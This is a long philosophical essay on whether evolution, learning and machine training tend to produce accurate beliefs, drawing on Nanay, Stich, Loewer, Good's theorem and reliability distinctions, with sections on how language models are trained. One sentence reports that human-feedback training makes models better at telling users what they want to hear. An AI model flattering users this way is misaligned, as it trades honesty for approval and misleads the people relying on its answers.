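# When Learning Systems Should Be Expected to Hold Accurate Beliefs

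## True beliefs, useful representations and what selects between them

Evolution, individual learning and machine training all select for success at something, and philosophers have long disputed whether this also tends to produce accurate beliefs. Nanay (2023), in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, uses two mice to show why it might not. Mouse A runs from anything that approaches, even the shadow of a plane, as though it were a cat. Mouse B runs only from things that smell like a cat and have visible whiskers. Mouse B makes fewer mistakes about what is a cat, but it fails to run from a cat without whiskers. Where such cats are common, mouse A is more likely to survive and breed.

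Real animals also react to shadows, even when doing so interrupts their search for food. *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance* describes an experiment in which Liden and Herberholz passed fast-moving shadows over young crayfish foraging in an artificial stream. No predator was present, but the crayfish either froze for several seconds or flipped their tails and shot backwards, away from the shadow and the food they expected.

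Most of an animal's alarms can be false even if its detector is fairly good. Autzen (2017), in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, gives the example of a cockroach that encounters a predator on one occasion in a hundred. It reacts to 90 per cent of predators, and also reacts on 5 per cent of the occasions when there is no predator. Over 10,000 occasions that makes 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so about 85 per cent of the alarms are false. The cockroach may do very well like this, even though the internal state that makes it run is usually wrong about the world.

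When does selection for success also produce accuracy, and what does it produce when it doesn't? These questions apply to a language model, which engineers train to produce text, as much as to a mouse.

### Belief, credence and accuracy

A belief is an internal state that represents the world as being some way and helps to guide what the system does. A wall thermometer's reading represents the temperature, but it isn't a belief because it doesn't guide anything the thermometer does. Philosophers have no agreed definition of belief, but this one is close to McKay and Dennett's working definition in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, which describes a belief as a functional state that embodies an organism's endorsement of some state of affairs as actual.

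Mouse A's alarm may not be a belief. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whose account Autzen examines, distinguishes tracking states that can trigger only one type of behaviour from "decoupled" states, which help to prompt different behaviours in different contexts. He counts only decoupled states as belief-like. A cockroach runs when it feels the gust of air from a striking toad's head, and the state that the gust produces has no other use. A mouse with a decoupled representation of a nearby cat might run, freeze or take another way home. If mouse A's alarm only ever makes it run, one could describe the alarm as a false belief that a cat is nearby, or as a trigger for running that involves no belief.

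Beliefs also come in degrees, called credences, which are expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. Accuracy is how closely a system's beliefs or credences match the facts. Measuring it numerically requires a scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the credence and the truth value (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). Lower scores mean greater accuracy. A credence of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.8² = 0.64, sixteen times as much, if it is false.

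*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) presents the score as a payment to the forecaster of one dollar minus the cost. The scheme is attractive because the Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster expects her best score only if she reports her actual credence. If her credence in rain is 0.8 and she reports *r*, her expected cost is 0.8(1 − *r*)² + 0.2*r*². This is 0.16 if she reports 0.8, and 0.20 if she reports either 0.6 or 1. A rule that used the distance without squaring it would not be proper, because she would expect to lose 0.32 by reporting 0.8 but only 0.20 by reporting 1, and so would have an incentive to exaggerate.

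A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report their real credences, but it doesn't by itself make those credences accurate. A forecaster whose credence is 0.8 expects to score best by reporting 0.8, even if that credence is foolish. When scores determine which forecasters stay in business, selection favors accuracy, because the badly informed score worse over time and drop out. Accuracy pressure is the extent to which a selection process, such as this one, rewards a system for more accurate beliefs.

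A useful representation, by contrast, is an internal state that helps a system succeed, whether or not it matches the world. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives an example from image recognition. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can do well by telling grass from sand. The state it uses to do this is useful as long as new photographs follow the same pattern, but it leads the classifier to label a cow on sand as a camel.

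Pressure toward accuracy acts mainly on ways of forming beliefs, and much less on single beliefs. Nanay imagines someone whose correct belief that there is a tiger in front of him doesn't help him, because he also believes that tigers are harmless and love teasing. Someone who mistakes a chocolate cake for a tiger, and believes that tigers are delicious, gets a good meal because of two false beliefs. Such cases are easy to invent for almost any belief, so little follows from them. It is more informative to ask whether a reliable mechanism for forming beliefs benefits a creature across the range of situations it meets.

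Even strong selection pressure need not produce accurate beliefs, because selection can only keep what has already appeared. The philosopher Richard Feldman objects to inferring human rationality from human survival on the grounds that a strategy may be advantageous without people actually using it.

### What the three processes reward

Natural selection makes inherited variants more common when they leave more descendants, and an animal's beliefs affect this only through what they lead the animal to do. Some philosophers still give truth a role by appealing to proper functions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* uses the example of the heart, which has the function of pumping blood because ancestral hearts pumped blood and this helps explain why hearts exist today. Cognitive systems might likewise have the function of producing true beliefs. But they would have this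 function because true beliefs helped ancestors survive, and the same entry notes that selection also seems to have kept some mechanisms that systematically produce false beliefs.

Learning within a lifetime changes one animal's habits and expectations. The animal becomes more likely to repeat acts that bring food and less likely to repeat acts that bring pain. Much learning also corrects expectations when events contradict them, which comes closer to rewarding accuracy. But the animal can learn this way only from events it experiences. A bird that gets sick after eating one moth and then avoids all similar moths will never find out that most of them were good to eat.

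Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes. Engineers choose a training objective, typically a "loss" that measures how badly the network did on some examples. The method calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter slightly to reduce the loss, makes the changes, and repeats this many times. Engineers could try to make truth the target by training a network on sentences labeled "true" or "false". Levinstein and Herrmann point out that such a network learns to predict the labels, which match the truth only if they contain no mistakes. If the people who wrote the labels shared a popular misconception, a network that represented the common belief could score better than one that represented the truth.

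None of the three processes rewards truth directly. Each may reward it indirectly, but they differ in ways that affect how much. An animal's brain constantly uses energy, so a belief has to help the animal enough to make up for the energy it takes to maintain. A standard training loss does not penalize computation inside a network of fixed size, but the network's capacity is limited, so one use of it can crowd out another. Gradient descent also gets a signal from each batch of examples, whereas natural selection acts only through the survival and reproduction of whole organisms.

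Gradient descent trains a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a passage, for instance "New Orleans is in", and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is a strictly proper scoring rule, but it scores forecasts about the text, and the text may be false. In one form of later training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely, usually with help from a second model that has learned to predict the ratings. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that such methods make models better at telling users what they want to hear. In another form, the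 model works on tasks that a program can grade, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests, and training strengthens whatever led to a good grade.

### From the goal to the means

A system can have beliefs even if its training rewarded something else. Some critics of language models say that a system which only predicts the next word cannot have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reply with the example of an investor who cares only about the return on her money, but who probably relies on beliefs about firms to make it. The same point holds more generally in decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. An agent that maximises expected utility combines credences with utilities, which are numbers for how much it wants each outcome, and the credences matter to it only because they improve its choices. Herrmann and Levinstein add that people are partly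 products of a process that maximises genetic fitness, yet they still track the truth, at least in some domains and some of the time.

This reply is convincing against the inference, but it establishes nothing more. The investor is a person, so everyone already grants that she has beliefs. A mechanical rule that buys a share whenever its price rises above its 200-day average might earn the same return without representing anything about any firm. The fact that accurate beliefs would be useful to a system does not show that it has them either, as Levinstein and Herrmann accept. They regard whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question.

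They also distinguish two ways in which accuracy pressure can fail. In the first, a system has beliefs, but little or nothing favours true ones. Their example is Smead's work on strategic interactions in which creatures gain an evolutionary advantage by misperceiving the payoffs. In the second, nothing favours having beliefs at all, or selection works against having them, as in models of when an organism benefits from learning from its environment before it acts.

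These failures would leave different things inside a system. A creature that misperceives its payoffs has a representation of its situation, and an observer with good enough instruments could find it and see that it is wrong. The share-buying rule has no such representation. This difference matters for detecting a language model's lies from its internal states, because the method requires the model to have beliefs, whether or not they are accurate. Mouse A could be either kind of system, depending on whether its alarm state does anything besides make it run.

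Selection in Smead's example actively favours error, rather than merely failing to favour truth. When a particular misperception helps a creature succeed, we would expect the creature's mistakes to lean in a predictable direction. If accuracy made no difference to success, we would have no reason to expect a consistent bias, and some beliefs might be true by luck or because the true ones happened to be easier to form.

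### The main positions

W. V. Quine and Daniel Dennett, among many others, held that natural selection leaves creatures with mostly true beliefs, or at least weeds out creatures that are persistently wrong. Stephen Stich replied that selection can favour an error-prone way of forming beliefs when some errors do far more harm than others. Nanay takes an intermediate view, on which reliable accuracy is advantageous for the representations that directly guide action, such as those of where an apple is and how wide to open the hand. Dennett later allowed an exception, arguing with McKay that certain "positive illusions" are adaptive although false. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman holds that evolution has tuned perception to fitness and not to the structure of the world.

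Other positions concern whether a system will have beliefs or a world model at all. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that the function of cognition is to deal with complexity in the environment, which implies that cognition may not be worth having in a simple enough environment. Some machine learning theorists argue that an agent able to achieve many different goals must contain an accurate model of its world. Emily Bender and her colleagues deny that the text language models produce rests on any model of the world, and Murray Shanahan denies that a bare next-word predictor has any notion of truth or falsehood. Levinstein and Herrmann think that the ability to tell truth from falsehood might be very useful for predicting text, and that it takes experiments to find out whether a given model has this ability.

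## The view that true beliefs serve almost any goal

The usual reason for expecting accuracy is that animals with false beliefs tend to die. In a line listed on Quotewise, Quine says that creatures whose inductions are persistently wrong have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". An induction is an expectation about new cases based on old ones, such as a bird's expectation that a red berry will make it sick because other red berries did. Any two things are alike in some respect, so the bird has to respond to the resemblances that matter. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine suggests only that natural selection gave animals a sense of similarity that fits nature well enough for "reasonable success" in simple predictions. On his account, scientists had to move from this sense of similarity to one that their hypotheses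 determine.

Dennett argued that natural selection leaves a creature with mostly true beliefs, because a capacity for belief would not help an animal survive unless those beliefs were mostly true. Similar reasoning may apply to learning within a lifetime. Dennett (1974) compares natural selection with the Law of Effect, the psychological principle that animals repeat rewarded responses. But both select for successful behaviour, and a further argument is needed to show that the beliefs behind that behaviour are true.

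Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, supports this view by asking what beliefs are for. Each desire has the function of bringing about a particular result, such as getting food or watching Tottenham Hotspur play football, whereas beliefs have the function of helping whichever desires are active to select actions that will satisfy them. To do this, beliefs must carry information about the environment. Someone who knows that the stream is north of the camp can go there to drink or to fish, or stay away because bears drink there. A false belief about the stream might happen to help with one of these, but it is unlikely to help with all of them. Papineau thinks people can't simply believe what they would like to be true because beliefs that followed their wishes would be useless for choosing actions.

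Ruth Millikan also explains belief by its biological function, but on her account something can have a function and rarely perform it. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, and almost all fail, but selection preserved them because a few succeeded. Similarly, beliefs might have the function of matching the world and still be mostly false, as long as the true ones were useful enough.

A simpler argument leaves evolution out. Wrenn (2010), in *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable*, calls it the standard argument, although he rejects it. If you correctly believe that an action will achieve your goal, and you take that action, you will achieve your goal. Nearly any other belief might also help you work out what to do, and if you reason well from true premises, you will reach a true conclusion. So it is useful for all your beliefs to be true, whatever you want. Wrenn objects that people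 don't always do what they set out to do. Someone who correctly believes that aspirin will cure her headache might swallow a sugar pill that a prankster has put in the aspirin bottle.

The argument doesn't show how valuable accuracy is, or whether a somewhat more accurate belief helps at all, even if people usually succeed and reason well enough.

### How much a forecast is worth

Loewer's *The Value of Truth* (1993) gives a more exact argument, using a theorem from decision theory. Suppose someone always chooses the action with the highest expected utility and can get some information for free before she chooses. By this theorem, getting the information never lowers her expected utility, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will lead her to a better choice.

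Philosophers usually call this Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. Leonard Savage had proved a form of it in 1954, and Ramsey (1990) had done so even earlier in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note from the 1920s that was published posthumously. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another early version in a 1931 paper.

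Suppose the probability of rain is 0.3, and you are deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it has a value of 8 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a value of 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, which averages 7. Without a forecast, carrying the umbrella is the better choice.

Suppose you have a free forecast that is right 60 per cent of the time on both dry and wet days. In 100 days, about 70 will be dry and 30 wet. The forecast will be "dry" on 42 of the dry days and 12 of the wet ones. Over those 54 days, you get 420 if you leave the umbrella at home and 432 if you carry it. Carrying it is therefore better even when the forecast is "dry", so the forecast doesn't improve your results.

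A forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time will be "dry" on 63 dry days and 3 wet ones. Leaving the umbrella at home on those 66 days yields 630, and carrying it on the other 34 yields 272, for a total of 902, or 9.02 a day.

| Forecast | Probability of a dry day when the forecast is "dry" | Average payoff | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8 | – |
| Right 60% of the time | 0.78 | 8 | 0 |
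| Right 90% of the time | 0.95 | 9.02 | 1.02 |
| Always right | 1 | 9.4 | 1.4 |

Leaving the umbrella has the higher expected payoff only if your credence in rain is below 0.2. A forecast has to be right about 63 per cent of the time before it can bring your credence below that threshold. Greater accuracy helps you only if it can change what you do, so an improvement from 50 to 60 per cent doesn't benefit you.

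The same forecast may be worth something to somebody else. If your neighbour dislikes umbrellas more than you do, so that carrying one is worth only 7.5 to her, she should leave it at home when the 60 per cent forecast is "dry", and she gains 0.15 a day. The pressure towards accuracy can therefore be uneven. A process that rewarded creatures only for success at your umbrella problem would not favour one whose forecasts were right 60 per cent of the time over one that guessed. It might favour the more accurate creature if creatures had many different decisions to make.

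### Why free information can't hurt, and when it can

The proof is short. One way to respond to a forecast is to ignore it and do the same thing whatever it turns out to be. Someone who looks at the forecast can still do that, but she can also choose a different action for each result. Having the extra options can't make her best option worse. In symbols, with *e* for the possible results and *a* for the available actions:

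Σₑ P(*e*) maxₐ EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(*e*) EU(*a* | *e*)

The left side is the expected utility of looking and then choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing immediately. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two sides differ only in the order of the first two operations. Ahmed and Salow compare the proof to a government's choice of tax system in *Don't Look Now*. A government that wants the highest total income after tax will do at least as well by picking the best system for each American state separately as by using any single system for the whole country.

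Ramsey drew the same idea as a curve. In the umbrella problem, the curve would show your best expected payoff at each credence in rain. It falls from 10 at a credence of 0 to 8 at a credence of 0.2, then stays flat. A forecast moves your credence from 0.3 to one of two new values, which average 0.3 when weighted by their probabilities. With the 60 per cent forecast, the new values are about 0.22 and 0.39, both on the flat part, so you gain nothing. With the 90 per cent forecast, they are about 0.05 and 0.79, and you gain because the lower one is on the slope. The curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it, so a forecast can't lower your average payoff.

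*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends this result to uncertain information, where people become more or less confident of something without becoming certain, as when they judge a cloth's color by candlelight.

The theorem has other conditions. Looking is "free" only if it takes no money or time and means missing no other opportunities, and the lost time and opportunities can be substantial. Looking must also leave the choice unchanged. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. In Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography could first find out who the villain is, but then she would no longer enjoy the novel.

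The agent must also expect to use the information well. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who knows that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. He also imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusions from the evidence and then picks the worst action. Neither should want more information. This condition matters a great deal for animals and trained systems, because nothing ensures that one with a better detector will also respond well to what it detects.

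Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger failure, caused by blurred perception. A clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, but no marks on its face. When the hand is at 53, you can tell from a quick look only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so you become fairly confident that the number is even, when it is odd. The same thing happens wherever the hand is. If you can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the number is odd, or 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it is even, looking at the clock will always lead you to buy the losing bet, so you would do better not to look.

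Ahmed and Salow argue that you can't tell exactly what your evidence is, just as you can't tell exactly where the hand is, so you can't use your exact evidence to decide when to reverse the bet. Philosophers disagree about whether perception ever works like this. Ahmed and Salow claim only that this view of perception isn't obviously false, and that Good's theorem is therefore less obvious than it looks.

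Other exceptions depend on how people ought to make decisions. Many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences. If having both is nevertheless reasonable, as some decision theorists think, then it can be reasonable to refuse a free clue about the draw, because the clue might lead someone to choose an option they now reject. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, find that the theorem also fails for people with imprecise credences, on the plausible decision theories for such people.

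Exceptions also arise when somebody predicts what you will do. In one of Schwarz's examples, a psychologist has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes you would choose without help. A friend offers you a note naming the box with the dollar, and you think the note is 90 per cent likely to be right. You get the dollar if you don't read the note, but can expect only 90 cents if you read it and follow it. Skyrms shows that there are further exceptions under evidential decision theory, which judges an action partly by what it would be evidence for. These cases are important in decision theory, but a mouse is unlikely to encounter them.

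Ahmed and Salow suggest replacing "look before you leap" with the principle that you should make your action depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so freely. You may not need to learn the answer. In their example, a computer places your bet according to the material a coin is made of, and you never find out what the material is. This principle is safer than Good's, but it is less helpful to anyone who hopes to show that selection favours true beliefs, because the benefit comes from fitting the action to the world. A true belief is one way to do that, and a simple mechanism with no beliefs may be another.

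### From information to truth

Loewer uses the theorem to compare policies for forming beliefs. Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.6. One action is worth 10 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The other is worth 8 if the claim is false and nothing if it is true. If you act now, your best choice is the first action, which has an expected value of 6. If you could first come to believe whichever of the claim and its negation was true, you could expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, a gain of 3.2. If you came to believe whichever was false, you would always choose the wrong action and get nothing.

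This comparison is somewhat artificial. Nobody who knew that her belief was false would go on believing it, so Loewer has to suppose that she forgets which policy she chose. But the same fact also supports him, since it is hard to see how a rational person could set out to have false beliefs. He concludes that she has reason to want true beliefs about the things her decisions depend on. He doesn't claim to show that she has reason to want true beliefs about anything else, or that nothing could outweigh this reason.

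Loewer was replying to Stephen Stich, who had argued that most of us would not value true beliefs if we saw clearly what they were. In one of Stich's examples, a man called Harry thinks his morning flight leaves at nine, but it leaves at eight and then crashes. Harry's false belief saves his life because it makes him arrive too late to board.

Loewer replies that a gamble can be good even if it turns out badly. If you lose $1,000 when someone draws an ace and win $1,000 otherwise, you should take the bet, though you will sometimes lose. He then assigns probabilities and values to Harry's case. The plane is equally likely to leave at eight or at nine, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the eight o'clock plane will crash. If Harry leaves home at seven, he gets 10 for catching his plane, or 0 if it crashes. If he leaves at eight, he gets 11 for catching a nine o'clock flight and 8 for missing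 an eight o'clock one.

If Harry doesn't check the departure time, he should leave at seven, which has an expected payoff of 9.9. His expected payoff rises to 10.4 if he finds out the true time and falls to 9.0 if he comes to believe the wrong one (Loewer prints 8.9, but his table gives 9.0). Harry was therefore right to want the true time, even though he was unlucky.

Stich has another objection, which doesn't depend on bad luck. In *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich (1991) starts from the idea that a belief is a brain state that is true or false only because we have a way of matching such states to claims about the world. We match the belief that someone would express as "Thales drank water" to the claim that a certain Greek sage drank H₂O. But we might have matched it to the claim that he drank either H₂O or XYZ, an imaginary liquid. The belief would then be "TRUE*", a property similar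 to truth but distinct from it, if he drank either liquid. There are countless such properties. Stich thinks that our culture picked out truth by historical accident, and that some of the others would probably serve us better.

Stich imagines a genie who offers to change the way we think so that we end up with more true beliefs. He doesn't see why we should accept unless someone can show that truth is more useful than all of its rivals. A rival is easy to make up in Harry's case. We can call the belief that the plane leaves at nine "true%" if it really leaves at eight, and vice versa, and call every other belief true% just when it is true. Harry would have been better off with true% beliefs.

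Loewer answers that Harry had no reason to want true% beliefs beforehand, as the 9.0 shows. If he learned that they were better for him, he would in effect have learned that the eight o'clock plane was going to crash. He would then stay off it without believing anything false.

Loewer admits that Harry would do better with beliefs that are "true!" than with true ones. A belief about the departure time is true! if acting on it would bring Harry the best result he could actually get. A policy that gave him true! beliefs would be worth 10.48, slightly more than the 10.4 for true ones. But if Harry can only check the timetable, his best way to get a true! belief is to believe the timetable, which will work 99 times in 100. To do better, he needs to know about the crash, and if he could know about it, true beliefs about the crash would also be worth 10.48. The apparent advantage of true! beliefs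 therefore comes from knowing more.

I find this reply convincing, but it doesn't answer all of Stich's challenge. Stich also argues that truth is too miscellaneous a property to matter much, since the links between our thoughts and their objects have little in common. Loewer says that money isn't a natural kind either, and nobody thinks this makes it worthless. That seems right to me, though it only removes one reason to doubt that truth matters. Reisner (2016), in *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief*, suspects that Stich has had less influence than one might expect because his main argument depends on disputed claims like these about reference and truth.

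Wrenn thinks that Stich's argument fails but that Stich's rivals to truth are still a problem. Suppose that sturdy hammers happen to be blue and fragile ones yellow. Blue hammers are then better for driving nails because they are sturdy, not because they are blue. Wrenn says truth is like blueness. Call a belief "helpful" if you would get what you wanted by acting on it, or if your actual ways of reasoning would lead you from it to other helpful beliefs. Some true beliefs are unhelpful because you would bungle the action, and some false ones are helpful because you would bungle it in a lucky way. Once we know a belief is helpful, learning that it is also true makes success no more likely. Wrenn concludes that truth doesn't cause our successes, and so isn't valuable as a means to them.

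An obvious objection is that Wrenn defines helpfulness by success, so it is no surprise that nothing else seems to matter once we know that a belief is helpful. One could argue in the same way that sturdiness doesn't help a hammer drive nails, since it makes no difference once we know that the hammer "would drive the nail". Wrenn replies that helpfulness is no more contrived than truth, given how miscellaneous truth is. I don't think this reply is enough, because a bird can respond to signs that a berry is poisonous, but there are no general signs of helpfulness.

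Wrenn's conclusion makes little difference to what selection will produce. He allows that true beliefs may often be helpful, and that we may benefit from pursuing them. If the hammers that work happen to be blue, people who keep buying working hammers will end up with blue ones, even though the colour does nothing. Similarly, selection for helpful beliefs will produce mostly true ones if helpful beliefs are usually true. Where truth and helpfulness diverge, we should expect selection to favour helpful beliefs over true ones.

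### Expected payoffs and actual ones

Loewer's calculations use the agent's own probabilities. He says they establish the *subjective* instrumental value of true belief, which is what makes true belief rational to seek. Its *objective* instrumental value depends on the real probabilities. If someone thinks a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads when the chance is really 30 per cent, it is rational for her to bet on heads, but she would do better to bet on tails.

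The difference also matters in the umbrella example. Suppose you think a forecast is right 90 per cent of the time, but it is right only 60 per cent of the time. You expect to gain 1.02 a day by following it. Instead, you leave your umbrella at home too often, and your average payoff falls from 8 to 7.88. You would have been better off without the forecast, even though it carries some information about the weather.

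Evolution and training respond to what actually happens, so we are concerned here with objective value. A theorem about what a rational agent should expect does not by itself show that accurate creatures will leave more descendants. It does apply to them if we replace the agent's credences with the real frequencies of events, and if the creatures respond to information in a way that suits those frequencies. But we need some reason to think that they respond that way.

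Loewer accepts that free information can have negative objective value, and that in principle we might always be in situations like Harry's. His reasons for thinking we aren't are mostly empirical. People who check accurate timetables catch more trains, and doctors who run tests before treating patients get better results. Our credences also seem fairly close to the real probabilities most of the time. He adds that if people had often been in Harry's position, they wouldn't have survived long enough to invent aeroplanes.

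These are good reasons to believe that truth is usually useful to people now. They are less useful for explaining why selection should favour accuracy, because the claim about survival assumes much of what we wanted to explain. Timetables and medical tests are also favourable examples, since people made them to answer questions that decisions depend on and worked to make them reliable. An animal has no such assurance about its senses, and we can't assume that a new system's training will provide it.

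### Truth as part of what belief is

Some philosophers think that we don't need to show that true beliefs are useful, because nothing could have mostly false beliefs anyway. Donald Davidson asked how we could understand people whose language we didn't know at all. Suppose they say a certain word whenever it rains. We would guess that the word means "rain", but this assumes that they can usually tell when it is raining. If they might be wrong every time, the word could mean anything. So we have to assume that they are right about most things, at least as far as we can judge. Philosophers call this the principle of charity.

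Davidson thought that charity was more than a useful rule for translators. He held that what our simplest beliefs are about depends on what usually causes them, and that a belief's content depends partly on its relations to many other beliefs. If someone says that "cats" are made of stone, lay eggs and live on the moon, we should start to doubt that he is talking about cats.

Even if Davidson is right, someone can hold thousands of dull true beliefs, such as that cats are animals and that animals move, and still be wrong about many other things, like whether there is a cat behind the door. An interpreter who applies the principle of charity also starts from her own beliefs, and it takes further argument to show that the beliefs she agrees with are true.

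Others say that belief "aims at truth". Reisner finds two ideas behind this slogan. One is that the role of beliefs is to represent the world accurately, and the other is that people usually form and change them in response to what they take to be the case. Papineau accepts something like this as a description of how evolution designed us. But some philosophers, whom he calls doxasticists, treat it as a rule and think that only something sensitive to the rule counts as a believer.

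Papineau disagrees, and imagines a community of "schmelievers" to show why. They have states which track the truth, respond to perception and guide action exactly as beliefs do, but they don't accept any general requirement that these states be true. He thinks that a schmeliever who is wrong about how many blades of grass there are on his lawn has done nothing wrong if nothing depends on it. Doxasticists might deny that she has beliefs. But she would find food and avoid tigers as well as we do, so whether her states count as beliefs would make no difference to natural selection.

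A definition of belief is a poor basis for predicting what a selecting process will produce. Suppose that engineers train a robot and read one of its internal states as "the door is locked", then notice that the state is usually active when the door is open. Following Davidson, they might decide that it means "the door is open". If no reading makes the robot's states match its surroundings reasonably well, they might decide that it has no beliefs. Either way, they can still say that believers have mostly true beliefs. But they will have to examine the robot to find out whether it is a believer, and if it keeps walking into locked doors, it will need more training whatever they call its internal states.

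## The view that costly errors make unreliable beliefs worth having

Stich argues that evolution can favor unreliable beliefs because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose one animal concludes that it is in danger on very slight evidence, while another waits for stronger evidence. The first animal will have more false beliefs and fewer true ones, but its mistakes usually lead only to a short run, whereas the second animal's mistakes may kill it. In a passage that Nanay quotes, Stich says that "it is often better to be safe (and wrong) than sorry". Philosophers now call this the better-safe-than-sorry argument.

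Stich first made the argument in 1981, against Dennett, who replied that selection could favour false beliefs only in rare circumstances. Nanay doubts that these circumstances are rare. For example, wherever food is scarce and eating is safe and takes little effort, an animal benefits from treating anything that might be food as food. In *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection*, Feldman (1988) thinks that some of Stich's criticisms of the case for human rationality rest on unsupported readings of psychological experiments. But he agrees that selection need not favour mainly reliable ways of forming beliefs.

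Alvin Plantinga makes a more radical claim. Selection acts only on what animals do, and he thinks that if naturalism is true, what they do depends on the physical properties of their brain states and not on what those states mean. *Belief, Truth, and Biological Function* (Sullivan-Bissett, 2014) quotes his phrase that the meaning of a belief would then be "invisible to natural selection". As Secular Frontier's *Plantinga’s Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted* explains, Plantinga infers that if there is no God and evolution produced our minds, our faculties are probably unreliable, so anyone who sees this has reason to distrust all her beliefs. Naturalists can reply that a brain state has its meaning partly because of what causes it and what it makes the animal do, so its meaning can't vary freely while the behaviour stays the same. The philosopher Evan Fales asks for a general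 procedure by which a monkey could form false beliefs about its food that still led it to act well, whatever other false beliefs it had, and he thinks nobody can provide one.

This reply does not defeat Stich's argument. "Believe that there is danger whenever there is the slightest sign of it" is a simple general procedure that produces many false beliefs but sensible decisions to flee. Sullivan-Bissett also points out that Fales compares true beliefs only with false ones. Even if Fales is right, selection might have favoured beliefs that are only roughly true.

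### Two kinds of reliability

Whether the cautious animal is unreliable depends on what "reliable" means. Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two probabilities:

- Head-to-world reliability = Pr(*p* | the animal believes *p*)
- World-to-head reliability = Pr(the animal believes *p* | *p*)

An animal with high head-to-world reliability is usually right when it believes that a cat is near. One with high world-to-head reliability usually notices when a cat is near. Autzen's cockroach has a world-to-head reliability of 90 per cent and a head-to-world reliability of only 15 per cent, so it misses few predators but most of its alarms are false. Godfrey-Smith calls head-to-world reliability "Cartesian", after Descartes, who wanted above all to avoid error, and world-to-head reliability "Jamesian", after William James, who warned that people who avoid every error also miss many truths.

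Nanay's mouse A, which runs from anything that approaches, has the higher world-to-head reliability, and mouse B, which misses cats without whiskers, has the higher head-to-world reliability. Suppose that 1,000 things, including 40 cats, approach each kind of mouse, and that mouse B never mistakes anything else for a cat. Running away always works and has a payoff of -1. Failing to run from a cat has a payoff of -100.

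| Mouse | Cats without whiskers | World-to-head reliability | Head-to-world reliability | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 or 20 | 100% | 4% | 1,000 |
| B | 5 | 87.5% | 100% | 535 |
| B | 20 | 50% | 100% | 2,020 |

Mouse B does better if there are only 5 whiskerless cats, and mouse A does better if there are at least 10. The result also depends on how much a mouse loses by running. If food were so scarce that a mouse lost 3 units with each run, mouse B would do better even with 20 whiskerless cats, because it would lose 2,060 units in total and mouse A would lose 3,000.

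A mouse that could always tell whether a cat was there would not have to choose between the two kinds of reliability. Sullivan-Bissett makes this point about the version of the argument in Stephens (2001), *When is it Selectively Advantageous to Have True Beliefs?*, in which it is safer to believe that a tiger is nearby even when the chance is small. Someone who was never wrong about tigers would be safe without any false beliefs, so the argument works only if we are fallible. She grants that we are. A real mouse gets evidence of varying strength and has to react once the evidence is strong enough. If it reacts to weaker evidence, it will notice more cats but also raise more false alarms.

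The best point on the scale can differ for different things in the same environment. Nanay imagines an animal that lives among dangerous predators and many poisonous things that look like food. It should react to every possible predator but eat only what it is fairly sure is food. He concludes that neither kind of reliability is advantageous in every environment, and that we therefore can't say in general that selection favours correct beliefs.

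This conclusion is right if it means that selection won't always maximise either probability. But it doesn't follow that accuracy makes no difference to selection. A mouse with keener senses could run from all 40 cats and from only 100 of the 960 harmless things. It would lose 140 in total, far less than either of Nanay's mice. Keener senses may take more resources to grow and run than they save, but that is a different reason for inaccuracy from the one Stich gives.

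### The frog that never makes a mistake

The cautious mouse's beliefs are reliable in one way, since it is good at noticing cats. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, argue that selection can favour an animal whose beliefs are less reliable in both ways.

Roche and Sober first consider a pond where all the frogs form beliefs about the same question. If each frog does better when it believes the truth, the frog that makes the fewest mistakes will do best. To get a different result, they give the frogs different questions.

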